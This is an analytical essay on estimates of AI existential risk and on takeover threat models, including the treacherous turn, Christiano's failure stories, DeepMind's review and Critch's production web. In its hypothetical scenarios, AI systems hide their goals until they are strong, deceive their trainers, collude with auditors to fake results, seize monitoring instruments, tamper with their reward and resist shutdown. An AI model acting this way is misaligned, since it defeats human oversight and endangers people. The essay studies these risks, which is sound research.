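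This limit doesn't exclude partition dependence, because a respondent could rule out one scenario and still split the total evenly among the other five. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, which makes some pull toward equal shares likely, because people favor equal shares when they know little. Still, opposing views seem to explain more of the result than an even split does.

A pull of 0.3 would be strong enough to matter. The table below shows the estimated effect of combining the three misaligned-AI scenarios into one, leaving four options, if people's beliefs didn't change and the pull stayed at 0.3.

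| Cause | Actual mean, six options | Belief with the pull removed | Predicted mean, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 49% | 49% | 41.5% |
| War and misuse | 26% | 23% | 31% |
| Other | 25% | 29% | 27.5% |

(The third column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Misaligned AI would still come first, but its lead over war and misuse would shrink from 23 points to about 10. Removing the pull hardly changes the 49%, because an equal split would also have given misaligned AI half. So the finding that misalignment accounts for roughly half of the risk holds even if there was a moderate pull, though a shorter list would probably have produced a lower figure.

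The same problem affects the 2025 Delphi study, where each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm. An expert who split them evenly would give "catastrophic" 20%, and the highest average for any risk was 21.5%. The experts can't all have split their points evenly, since their averages differed between risks and fell when they imagined better safety measures. But a pull of 0.25 toward an even split would contribute 5 percentage points to every risk, and no risk fell below 5% even with those measures. Some of the lowest ratings could therefore reflect the five-level scale as much as any fear of catastrophe.

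### Counting a war that AI helped to start

Totals can also shift because of attribution, the rule for deciding which cause a disaster counts under. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists each group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100: 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts, 2% for nuclear and biological experts, and 4.75% for general experts on existential risk.

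To compare such figures with estimates for nuclear war or pandemics, one has to know which category includes mixed cases, such as a nuclear war that begins with an AI system's false alarm or a pandemic that terrorists engineer with AI's help. Suppose a forecaster imagines 10,000 equally likely futures, of which 100 end in extinction. A misaligned AI system directly causes 30 of those 100. Nuclear war causes 35, of which 20 would not have happened without AI. Engineered pandemics cause 30, and 20 of those also needed AI. Something else causes the other 5.

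| Rule | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemic | Other | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the nearest cause | 30 | 35 | 30 | 5 | 100 |
| Count it as AI if it needed AI | 70 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| Count it under every cause that applies | 70 | 35 | 30 | 5 | 140 |

The forecaster's beliefs are the same in every row, but the risk from AI rises from 0.3% to 0.7% when the rule changes. The third rule also makes the total look like 1.4% instead of 1%.

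Different rules for what counts as an AI catastrophe could explain part of the gap between studies. In the 2021 survey, a war counted if it would not have happened without AI, as in the second row. AI Impacts asked about "future AI advances causing human extinction" without specifying how to count such a war, so two researchers with identical expectations could give different answers. Different rules can't easily explain why the superforecasters and the AI experts disagreed by a factor of about eight, because both groups took part in the same tournament.

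### Better survey designs

The most direct way to measure partition dependence is to split a group of AI safety researchers at random, show one half a single entry for misaligned AI and the other half three, and compare the totals. AI Impacts has randomly assigned question wordings, which shows that this is practical in a large survey. It would be harder with 75 respondents, because their answers vary so much that only a large effect would be detectable.

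Researchers could also ask for frequencies, such as the number of futures out of 1,000 in which something happens. Tversky and Koehler found that people's estimates for the parts of an event added up to more than their estimate for the whole, but the excess was smaller when they gave frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking for frequencies would probably reduce the problem without removing it, since the mechanics in Fischhoff and colleagues' study gave their answers as numbers of cars out of 100 and still moved too few cars to "all other problems".

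*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found in two studies that people's probability estimates depended on the number of categories even when they gave a range instead of a single number.

To improve estimates for the catch-all category, researchers could ask respondents to write down their own scenarios before seeing the list, and could test whether people using the definitions sort the same events in the same way. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* supports both ideas indirectly, because it found that forgotten causes and unclear categories made the catch-all too small, but that finding doesn't prove that either remedy works.

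Asking the same person about a whole and its parts would expose contradictions within that person's answers, whereas AI Impacts' design can only reveal them between groups. Someone who gave 10% to extinction from AI advances and 15% to extinction from uncontrolled AI could then compare the two answers and change one. Fischhoff's results suggest that many people would need the contradiction pointed out to them, since his participants broke the rule however he asked the question.

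Another option is to estimate the pull towards equal shares with a model like the one above, then subtract it. Decision analysts have done this, and there is preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence. The correction needs an estimate of w for the people surveyed, and nobody has published one for AI safety researchers. Until someone does, a survey could report its results under several plausible values of w, so that readers can see whether the ranking of causes changes.

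## Do the AI takeover scenarios all begin with misalignment?

Three of the scenarios in the 2021 survey, which together received about half of the probability, involve AI systems with goals that people did not intend. All three end with AI systems in control of the future and humans unable to regain it. It is harder to tell whether they also start from the same failure, because they reach that ending in very different ways.

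### A fast takeover by one system

The best-known takeover scenario comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A developer trains an AI system in a world much like today's, and the system ends up with a goal that people would not endorse. Its trainers may have rewarded it for something crude, such as maximising production, or it may have picked up an unrelated goal during training. It quickly becomes far more capable than people at every task, perhaps by repeatedly improving its own design, which is called an *intelligence explosion*.

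Power helps with almost any goal, and people might try to switch an AI system off or change its goals. A system that understands this will behave well while it is weak, prepare in secret, and take over once nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops cooperating a *treacherous turn*.

Clarke, one of the survey's authors, and Martin compared seven takeover scenarios in 2021, including this one. They thought a superintelligent system would probably understand very well what people wanted, but its own goal would give it no reason to care. They considered it unlikely that the system would take an instruction too literally, as the machine does in popular versions of this story. They also thought this scenario depends little on competition, although a race might have encouraged the developer to neglect safety.

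### Part 1: getting what you measure

Christiano doubted that failure would look like this. Both stories in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019) involve many AI systems that spread through the economy while the technology improves gradually.

Part 1 rests on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that aren't. A campaign can learn how to win a man's vote by trying different messages and counting the results, but it can't learn by trial and error how to help him decide whether the candidate would create the kind of society he wants. Machine learning widens the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goals, because it works by trying a huge number of strategies and keeping the ones that score well.

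Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safe. At first, the system does this by catching more criminals. Eventually it learns to hide the force's failures and intimidate people who complain, because that works better. Similarly, investors who want their money to do good have AI advisers that have learnt to convince them it is doing good.

At first people notice these problems and choose better measures. But correcting the systems becomes too complicated for humans, so they hand that work over to AI too, and judge it by another measurable target. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people really do get richer for a while.

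In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people could not simply reverse course. He compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees who have taken over all the work. By then, AI systems would be doing almost everything in the world, and their goals would conflict with undoing the change.

### Part 2: systems that seek influence

Part 2 adds systems that seek influence, which includes control of armies as well as the ability to persuade people. Training keeps behaviour that scores well, and a weak system that seeks influence has good reason to score well, because people give more responsibility to systems that please them. In Christiano's example, a system with the goal of making paperclips in the distant future could work out that it should perform well in training now, so training would keep it.

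He did not know how often training would produce such systems. It might do so often, because influence is useful for many different goals, and the goal people intended is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so the system may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to use this strategy.

In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems are hard to remove once they exist, because promoting the ones that seem honest rewards systems for seeming honest. There may be small failures at first, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes some systems to fail, and others fail when they face situations unlike anything in their training. If humans can no longer recover, the influence-seeking systems have no reason to keep cooperating. Christiano thinks the immediate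 destruction might look like any other breakdown of a complex society, except that powerful systems people can't get rid of would still be there afterwards.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned this step in the comments on *What failure looks like*. He argued that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police one another. He added that the world probably couldn't recover if every national leader launched a coup at the same time, but that this doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that many Chinese military commanders had become warlords in the early twentieth century without much coordination. Ngo later lowered his confidence in the scenario because it doesn't specify what the AI systems would control or how well they would have to cooperate.

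### How the three scenarios differ

Clarke and Martin used three main variables to distinguish the takeover scenarios: how fast AI improves, how many systems take over, and where their unintended goals come from. The table adds two more differences.

| | Fast takeover | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress | Sudden jump | Gradual | Gradual |
| Number of systems | One | Many | Many |
| Source of the unintended goal | Badly chosen training objective, or an unrelated goal learnt in training | Badly chosen training objective | Unrelated goal learnt in training |
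| Do the systems seek power? | Yes | Not in the original description | Yes |
| Is there a sudden break? | Yes, after the intelligence explosion | No | Usually, during a crisis |

The training objective can also be wrong to different degrees. In another of Christiano's stories, AI systems learn to make the world look good to human judges. A factory's AI colludes with the AI that audits it, and both report excellent results that never happened. People fix that problem and feel safe, until the systems are powerful enough to take over the cameras and other instruments that humans use to monitor them. Clarke and Martin thought the measures in part 1 would be closer to what people want and therefore harder to fake. They gave roughly even odds that the systems in part 1 would leave some humans alone, and lower odds in the factory story.

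Some of the differences in the table may not last. Christiano conceded in his comments that part 1 could be brief, with a robot takeover perhaps a year after things went wrong. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, thought the partial loss of control in part 1 was unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to fix the remaining problems and everyone else would lose control completely. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noted that Bostrom's treacherous turn closely resembles part 2, in which systems pass their tests until they no longer need to.

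O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues go further, arguing that all such paths tend to end with one dominant AI. Humans cooperate partly because each has skills that the others lack. An AI system that improves faster than its rivals could acquire all their skills and would then gain nothing by cooperating. If so, the number of systems matters less than the table suggests. However, scenarios can end the same way but begin differently. O'Connell and colleagues also assume that an uncontrollable AI would by default be misaligned, so their argument can't be evidence that misalignment is the shared cause.

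### The DeepMind review

*Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), a review by members of Google DeepMind's safety team, is the most systematic attempt to find a common starting point for AI takeover scenarios. It compares *threat models*, which are accounts of how AI could lead to catastrophe. Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* divides a threat model into a development model, which describes how people build powerful AI, and a risk model, which describes how that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

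The team sorted threat models by two technical causes. In *specification gaming*, a system scores well on the objective it was given in a way its designers did not want. For example, an AI rewarded for collecting power-ups in a boat-racing game kept collecting them without finishing the race. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns a goal that fits its training but is wrong in new situations, where it competently pursues something its designers did not intend.

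The review also distinguishes two paths from these causes to catastrophe. In the first, a misaligned system seeks power because power helps it achieve its goal. In the second, the danger comes from complicated interactions among systems that people depend on and can't easily stop. The team expected many AI systems to exist in every realistic case, so their presence alone doesn't put a scenario on the second path.

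The team placed ten threat models as follows:

- **Both causes, leading to power-seeking.** This is the largest group, with five models. It contains Christiano's part 2 and models by Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra, Ngo and Shah.
- **Goal misgeneralisation, leading to power-seeking.** Nate Soares expects a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. Evan Hubinger is concerned with systems that behave well in training in order to deceive their trainers.
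- **Specification gaming, leading to power-seeking.** Michael Cohen and colleagues describe a system that seizes control of its own reward.
- **Specification gaming, leading to harmful interactions.** This group contains Christiano's part 1 and Andrew Critch's production web, the story of automated companies described earlier.

No threat model combined goal misgeneralisation with harmful interactions, with or without specification gaming. The team put question marks in those two cells of its table and suggested they might be gaps in the literature.

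Team members then asked which threat model would most likely be behind an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, if one happened. In the model they agreed on, developers scale up existing kinds of AI and refine them with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a system's answers and training makes highly rated answers more common. Specification gaming and, to a slightly greater extent, goal misgeneralisation produce a system that plans towards a goal nobody intended. The system seeks power and hides this from its developers, who have no good way to inspect its reasoning. There are warning signs, but important people don't understand them and society responds inadequately. Of the existing threat models, Cotra's was the closest to this one.

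The team also thought that giving a system a scratchpad for memory and planning might bring this danger closer. AI agents now write out much of their reasoning, and in the Hugging Face attack this record helped investigators work out what the agents were trying to do. A scratchpad may therefore help a misaligned system plan, but it may also help people find those plans.

### One label, two repairs

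The two technical causes need different remedies. Suppose a company trains an AI assistant by having managers rate its reports. If the managers prefer good news, the assistant may learn to flatter them, which is specification gaming. The company can fix this by having the managers check the reports against the facts before rating them.

Even if the managers had rated every report perfectly, the assistant could have learnt the wrong goal. It could do its work only while it was running, so during training a system with the goal of being useful would have behaved identically to one with the goal of staying switched on. If the assistant had learnt the second goal, the difference would have appeared only when somebody tried to switch it off. Better ratings would not have revealed this goal misgeneralisation, because none of the ratings was wrong. The company would have needed training situations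 in which the two goals conflict, or a way to inspect the assistant's goal directly.

Five threat models in the review's table involve both causes, and according to the team, they would still hold if one of the causes were absent. The following counts show how many models would still hold if each cause were fixed.

| Repair | Models that no longer work | Models that still work |
|---|---|---|
| End specification gaming only | 3 | 7 |
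| End goal misgeneralisation only | 2 | 8 |
| End both | 10 | 0 |

These are counts of published threat models, not probabilities, and fixing one cause might make even the remaining scenarios less likely. But if the team classified the models correctly, most of the scenarios would still be possible after fixing either cause alone. "Misalignment" covers all ten models only because it includes both causes, so the label is not a good reason to expect research on better human feedback to prevent most takeovers.

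The boundary between the two causes is also uncertain. Cohen and colleagues model a system that is rewarded for keeping a room at the right temperature, as measured by a thermometer. Given what the system has observed, the reward could depend on the room's temperature or on the number the thermometer shows. A sufficiently capable system could run an experiment, find that only the number counts, and tamper with the thermometer. It might then use enormous resources to stop anyone from interfering with its reward.

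The DeepMind team called this specification gaming. Cohen replied that his discussion of the two interpretations was fundamentally about how goals generalise, and another reader who worked through the same threat models also thought it was closer to goal misgeneralisation. There are good arguments for both classifications. The reward depended on a measurement that the system could corrupt, which fits specification gaming. But the measurement was accurate throughout training, and the system went wrong only when it chose between two goals that fitted the same evidence, which fits goal misgeneralisation. A more precise measuring device would not help, since the system could tamper with that too.

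The team's strict definition of specification gaming adds to the problem, because it counts feedback as good only if it rewards exactly what a competent and well-intentioned AI would do. The team acknowledged that a single wrong rating among a huge number is then enough to classify a failure as specification gaming, even if that rating made no difference. Almost any real system would have received at least one wrong rating. A commenter added that people can reward only what they observe, which a system can fake. One of the review's authors agreed that it was too much to ask for feedback to be right in every possible situation.

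### The case for a single cause

Despite these complications, each scenario depends on misalignment, because the chain of events would break if the AI systems did what people intended.

In the fast takeover, an aligned system would still become extraordinarily powerful, but it would not use its power against people's wishes. In part 1, the police force's AI would reduce crime instead of complaints, and the investors' advisers would tell them when their money was doing no good. In part 2, a war or cyberattack might still cause a terrible breakdown, but people could repair the machines or switch them off afterwards. None of these outcomes would depend on the speed of progress or the number of systems.

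Carlsmith supports this view. He meant his analysis to cover fast and slow progress, one system and many, and both sources of unintended goals, as long as the systems end up seeking power and this leads to a catastrophe. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk about factors that increase the risk, Christiano said that one could remove almost every factor he mentioned and some risk would remain. The DeepMind team similarly concluded that alignment researchers agree more about the sources of risk than their arguments suggest.

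This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because misalignment was a condition for inclusion in both sources. Christiano wrote his essay to describe what happens "if we fail to solve intent alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. The DeepMind team looked at popular threat models in which the main source of risk was technical, and set aside those based on poor human decisions about how to use AI. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that most takeover scenarios begin with misalignment.

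### Could part 1 be a failure of institutions?

Part 1 is the hardest scenario to attribute to misalignment, because people and organisations already pursue whatever is easy to measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Christiano was describing a future catastrophe or current events. Tobias Baumann, another commenter, noted that this behaviour is common among humans, especially in organisations, and saw no clear reason why advanced AI would make it worse instead of better.

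Christiano answered that today's machine learning is particularly suited to goals that are easy to measure, because it mostly consists of trying things and doing more of what works. He agreed that this isn't a necessary feature of AI, but thought that overcoming it would in some sense require solving alignment. He also wrote in his essay that AI would amplify existing pressures in institutions, so on his account part 1 needs both the pressures and the technology.

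Competition also seems necessary. Clarke and Martin thought the scenario would probably require strong economic incentives or an international race, since it would otherwise be hard to explain why people kept deploying these systems after being warned of the consequences. Removing that pressure might therefore prevent part 1 as effectively as removing the misalignment would.

Whether an AI system is misaligned also depends on whose intentions count. Christiano's examples include companies that profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. If the owners want profit and don't care how they get it, an AI system that does this for them is doing what they intended. It harms the customers, but it is not misaligned under the definition used here. The AI advisers that deceive the investors they advise clearly are misaligned. Part 1 thus combines two kinds of failure, and better alignment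 between AI systems and their owners would directly address only the second.

In a more optimistic reply, Rohin Shah expected people to solve part 1 more or less by default, because they could use increasingly capable AI to improve their own reasoning. Better reasoning would help investors see through their advisers, but it would help the customers less if companies could use the same technology to become better at manipulation.

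### Is power-seeking an unnecessary step?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth accepted that unintended goals are dangerous but disputed the path the DeepMind team considered most likely. In a comment on the review, he asked why a catastrophe should need a system that plans to gain power and deceives people to get it. Training with human feedback already rewards answers that mislead their raters. He thought the most typical cases of specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation would lead to something like part 1, and that a story with fewer assumptions should be more probable.

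One of the review's authors, speaking only for himself, replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which does not help anyone looking for solutions. He put the odds that a catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception at about 20 to 1 (roughly 95%). He thinks this also suggests a remedy, because if a system knows it is doing something its designers did not intend, researchers can try to extract that knowledge.

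The rule that fewer assumptions make a story more probable does not settle this dispute. At those odds, 20 of every 21 catastrophes involve explicit deception. A story that leaves open whether deception occurs covers all 21, so it is more probable than a story that includes or excludes it. But a story that excludes deception covers only one, because the absence of deception is also an assumption. Wentworth therefore needs a separate argument that the odds are wrong.

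A commenter asked Wentworth how deception alone could destroy humanity, since a chatbot that likes to deceive people would deceive its users but have no reason to take over the world. Wentworth answered that AI will run much of the economy because this is profitable. Systems that happen to deceive people in ways that increase their own power will tend to make more money, so companies will use more of them. No system needs to plan this, just as a company can grow because its habits are profitable even if nobody chose them for that reason.

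The commenter accepted that specification gaming could then lead to catastrophe under the wrong social conditions. This supports misalignment as the starting point, since Wentworth's chain still begins with training that rewards the wrong behaviour. But in his chain the market has the role that a scheming system has in the DeepMind team's story. Detecting secret plans would therefore do little to prevent the catastrophe Wentworth describes, because the system may not have any.

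### Later versions of the threat models

Christiano later described the catastrophic versions of part 1 as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, which he considered the main way the problem becomes permanent. A reader quoted this clarification under his essay in about 2021. It conflicts with the DeepMind review, which placed part 1 on the path of harmful interactions a year later. If Christiano is right about his own scenario, only Critch's production web clearly remains on that path.

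A researcher who regularly presented the DeepMind review in talks later commented that they still endorsed its categories and its consensus threat model. The researcher was uncertain, though, how likely language models were to develop goals strong enough to make them deceive their trainers, compared with other ways AI could become dangerous.

According to a passage quoted by PM Global (2025), Google DeepMind (2025) assumes in its safety plan, described earlier, that progress will be approximately continuous. It makes this assumption because it wants to test safety measures as systems gradually improve. The assumption fits Christiano's two stories better than Bostrom's. If one system suddenly became superintelligent, there would be little time to learn from earlier failures.

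DeepMind's categories have also changed. In 2022 its safety team classified part 1 and the production web as threat models for misaligned AI, but under the definitions in the 2025 plan, both would probably be structural risks. Whether the two scenarios count for or against misalignment as a common cause therefore depends on which DeepMind document one uses.

The two technical causes roughly correspond to separate areas of current research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats defining a system's purpose and building a system that fulfils it as separate areas. Work in the first could reduce specification gaming, while work in the second would have to deal with goals that generalise badly. Assessing the risk of losing control is a third area, listed under a different heading.

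### Does misalignment explain a takeover?

Clarke and Martin defined AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future and have goals that are undesirable by human standards. Every takeover in this sense involves misalignment almost by definition, but that doesn't explain how the systems got their goals or why people gave them so much power.

The broader definition used here covers any case in which AI systems gain control and humans lose it, so a takeover need not involve misalignment. For example, people might deliberately give control to AI systems that do exactly what their designers intended. Saying that a takeover began with misalignment is therefore informative, because it rules out cases like this one and suggests a remedy.

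Even then, misalignment is only part of the explanation, because most of the threat models also require people to deploy dangerous systems and fail to respond to warnings. Critch described the central problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, which would make progress on both important. Researchers might discover how to build aligned AI, but a company in a hurry might not use the method. An engineer would trace the resulting takeover to the system's goal and a regulator would trace it to the company's decision, but changing either the goal or the decision could have prevented it.

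People who accept the argument also disagree about what counts as misalignment. Wei Dai suggested several dangers he thought Christiano's stories left out, including AI-generated propaganda so powerful that it makes everyone effectively insane. Christiano classified this as a different problem from intent alignment. Dai thought it looked like an extreme case of part 1, since persuasion is an easy goal to measure. If Christiano is right, alignment research might not prevent this catastrophe, because the propaganda system could be doing what its owner wants. Dai's classification would instead support the claim that misalignment is the common cause.

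Researchers could test the claim more easily if they decided whether a system is misaligned before looking at the harm it does. They could ask its developers and users to write down what they want from it, then compare its behaviour with their answers. A system that deceived its owner would count as misaligned, but one that manipulated customers on its owner's instructions would not. If systems that passed this test could still bring about part 1 together, part 1 would not have to begin with misalignment.

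## Which catastrophes could happen with aligned AI, and do they share another cause?

Suppose researchers solved alignment completely, so that every AI system pursued only the goals its operator intended. The three takeover scenarios could no longer happen as described. Any catastrophe that was still possible would need a cause other than misalignment, so this thought experiment is a good way to look for such causes.

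The thought experiment leaves open whether the system makes mistakes and whose intentions it follows. An aligned system can still make mistakes, because sharing its operator's goals doesn't give it the right information. The vaccine laboratory could still get a wrong prediction and let a virus escape. Developers and users can also want different things. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the AI company Anthropic said in September that its systems had blocked a request for help with research to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. That refusal followed the developer's intentions rather than the user's. In the thought experiment, the operator is whoever controls the system, which could be a company, an army or a thief with stolen weights.

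### War and weapons

Working for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, catalogued catastrophes that result from human decisions about powerful AI. He left out those in which AI systems clearly act against their operators, so most of his scenarios would survive full alignment. (He calls them all "misuse", although in many of them nobody sets out to do harm.)

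One of his stories is a "60-Second War" between the United States and China:

1. The two countries are in dispute over Taiwan and are also racing to build the most advanced AI. Each thinks the future may belong to the winner, so losing looks intolerable.
2. AI speeds up weapons research, and the arms race moves on to lethal bioweapons, swarms of drones and new kinds of nuclear weapons.
3. China invades Taiwan, and the fighting grows into a global war that does more damage than a nuclear war would.

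A war could also start by mistake. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch imagines two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons, each promising to annihilate the other if attacked. The systems retaliate automatically in one version and report to officers with public orders to retaliate in another. In both, a single malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. More reliable detection would help, and so would a less dangerous policy than answering threats with threats.

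A commenter on Critch's post described a version in which the AI systems are mostly aligned. AI military advisers sincerely recommend hair-trigger commitments, their leaders agree, and both are wrong about the danger. Carl Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely to incompetent systems, and thought an AI powerful enough for the job would also be good at forecasting the risk. The commenter replied that leaders might trust a system in war because it had done well at other things.

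Martin considers war the biggest threat in his catalogue, rating its severity high and its plausibility moderate, though he says his ratings are intuitive. RAND researchers examined six ways AI could cause a major war and think none is likely to do so directly, because leaders usually try to contain crises, nuclear deterrence discourages attacks, and human oversight limits the damage a machine can do. These views are closer than they seem, because RAND's argument depends on states keeping that oversight, and Critch's story begins after two states have weakened it.

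Smaller groups could also use AI-assisted weapons. Of the eight weapons technologies he reviewed, Martin is most worried about bioweapons and cyberattacks in the near term, because they rely heavily on software, can do great damage and are becoming easier to obtain. In this scenario, someone who wants to kill gets the skill they lack from an AI system, and existing defences fail to stop them.

### Seizing power with obedient machines

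People who try to seize power illegally have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the state running, so a coup can fail if enough of these helpers refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), is about the danger that AI could make such helpers unnecessary.

Such a coup might begin with a president, a general or the head of an AI company gaining control of systems that can do the work of soldiers and officials. The systems obey that person instead of the law, either because the operator openly instructs them to or because somebody has secretly trained them to. They gradually replace the people who could have stopped the coup by refusing to cooperate. The same systems can then watch and suppress the opposition.

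Alignment with the operator makes a coup easier, since a plotter could not rely on an army of machines with their own goals. Developers could instead obstruct a coup by training systems to refuse illegal orders, but those systems would put the law above their operator's wishes. The word "aligned" can describe both systems that follow their operator and systems that refuse illegal orders.

Martin covers similar dangers under "totalitarianism", in which one group permanently imposes its values on the rest of humanity. AI might give a dictatorship the military or economic strength to conquer other countries, or persuasive tools to spread without conquest. Or a democracy might introduce mass surveillance for a good reason, such as stopping terrorists from building AI-designed weapons, and never end it, so that protection against one catastrophe helps to cause another.

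He rates these scenarios as fairly severe but unlikely, partly because totalitarian states have been rare. But that is weak evidence if they have been rare because rulers needed so many people to cooperate. As Martin says, a modest increase in authoritarianism seems more likely than permanent global rule, and it would not be an existential catastrophe.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone taking it from them. Kulveit and colleagues wrote about this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to permanent disempowerment into four steps, and a country's public finances can illustrate them:

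1. **AI systems take over important decisions and work.** Companies replace their staff, and the government comes to rely on taxes from automated firms instead of taxes on wages.
2. **People lose meaningful influence.** They can no longer put pressure on the government by going on strike, and it depends less on their being healthy and educated.
3. **The ways of getting that influence back disappear.** Elections may continue, but undoing the change would mean shutting down the systems that supply everyone's food and income.
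4. **The loss becomes permanent.**

The third step is the hardest to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not disempower people, because they may keep the right to make the final decision, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. For example, a country could automate nearly all its work and its citizens could still vote for a different policy.

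In this example, every AI system does what the company or government using it wants. But citizens would have aligned systems too, and could use them to notice what was happening and organise against it. The debate over Critch's post, described below, is mainly about whether that would be enough.

### Small harms that weaken a society

Most of the mechanisms so far lead towards a single clear disaster or permanent arrangement. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that an existential catastrophe could also build up from harms that researchers usually consider less serious, such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs. In this *accumulative* scenario, the harms interact and slowly weaken democratic institutions, markets and trust between people. Eventually a modest shock that a healthier society would have absorbed sets off a series of failures from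 which civilisation never recovers.

An invented example shows why no single harm need look dangerous. Suppose that every year brings a shock, and that a healthy society can recover from all but one in 1,000. Its chance of an irreversible collapse within 50 years is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%.

If many small disruptions weakened it until one shock in 100 was too much, the chance would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

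An investigator might blame the last shock, but most of the increase in risk would have come from the earlier disruptions.

Martin's "Cascading Collapse" follows the same pattern. Hackers backed by a rogue state release an adaptive virus against another country's financial system. The virus spreads through the AI services that banks, hospitals and armies share, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and essential services. The AI systems fail because they are insecure, so this scenario could still happen if alignment were solved.

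He puts such stories in a category he calls "decay". He considers decay highly plausible but less severe than war, because it usually has no obvious path to an existential catastrophe. The lack of a clear path is the main weakness of the accumulative hypothesis. Societies have often recovered from collapse, and Kasirzadeh does not specify how much damage would make recovery impossible, so it is hard to tell whether a society is approaching that point.

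Her hypothesis also describes how harms combine but doesn't specify their sources. Misaligned systems could cause some of the small disruptions, and criminals or careless companies could cause others. An accumulative catastrophe could therefore have many causes, or a single one if one pressure produced most of the disruptions.

### Competition as the common cause

Critch suggests that this pressure is competition. His post describes a *robust agent-agnostic process*, which tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may be easier than persuading one member to stay away.

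He then tells several versions of the story of the production web, in which automated companies gradually escape human control. In one, software replaces managers before engineers, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, the banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract business, and stricter countries must follow or lose importance. All the versions end with companies using up resources that humans need to survive.

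Critch compares the competitive pressure in these stories to a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to faster rivals, so the economy continues towards automation without it. He therefore thinks that fixing or shutting down one AI system, or one company, may not be enough. He recommends reducing the pressure, finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another, and making sure that each system strongly prefers not to harm humanity.

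Competition also contributes to several of the other scenarios. The race for advanced AI raises the stakes of the war Martin describes, and in one of his decay stories companies under intense competition rush unreliable systems into everyday use. In another of his stories, however, much of the harm comes from too little competition, as a dominant AI company crushes its rivals, manipulates the media and escapes regulation.

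### Would aligned systems prevent the production web?

In the discussion of the post, Christiano and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy both objected that the AI systems in Critch's story seemed misaligned in the ordinary way. Christiano asked why an aligned chief executive would not "sit down with the board to discuss the situation openly". An aligned company should be happy to explain where things were heading and ask people to help avoid it. If food and oxygen ran short, an aligned system should work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

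He agreed that alignment doesn't automatically make a system successful at bargaining, and he did not claim that aligned systems could always solve the problem. Shulman went further, arguing that AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie about a coming extermination would warn the governments of the major powers that everyone, including their leaders, would die. Those governments can already force companies to obey, and they are few enough to negotiate with one another. He concluded that good alignment between each system and its operator would basically block Critch's scenarios, though he thought the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks.

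Critch answered that the conversation with the board would no longer be happening. At first the automated chief executive checks its decisions with the board, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement.

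A small game with invented payoffs shows the problem. The numbers say how well one board does, with higher numbers being better.

| | Rival keeps its meetings | Rival drops its meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the meetings | 3 | 1 |
| Drop the meetings | 4 | 2 |

A board gains by dropping its meetings whatever its rival does, so an honest adviser considering only this choice would recommend dropping them. Both boards then get 2, although each could have had 3. An agreement that both boards could enforce would solve this problem, which better advice about the choice in the table would not fix.

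Shulman's argument implies that the payoffs are different when extinction is the likely result. If the bottom-right number fell from 2 to 0, a board that expected its rival to drop the meetings would do better to keep its own meetings. But that assumes one company's restraint makes a difference, which is doubtful with thousands of companies. His argument is more convincing for a few powerful governments than for the boards in Critch's story.

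Christiano was not persuaded that Critch's chief executive was aligned. He considered it a typical case of misalignment when a system keeps its owner satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants. Critch preferred to see alignment as a matter of degree. He warned against treating an almost perfectly aligned system as perfectly aligned, because small errors accumulate. If a system makes the right decision 99.99% of the time, it has practically no chance of making a million independent decisions without an error. Not every error would be a disaster, though, and people could correct many of them if they were still checking.

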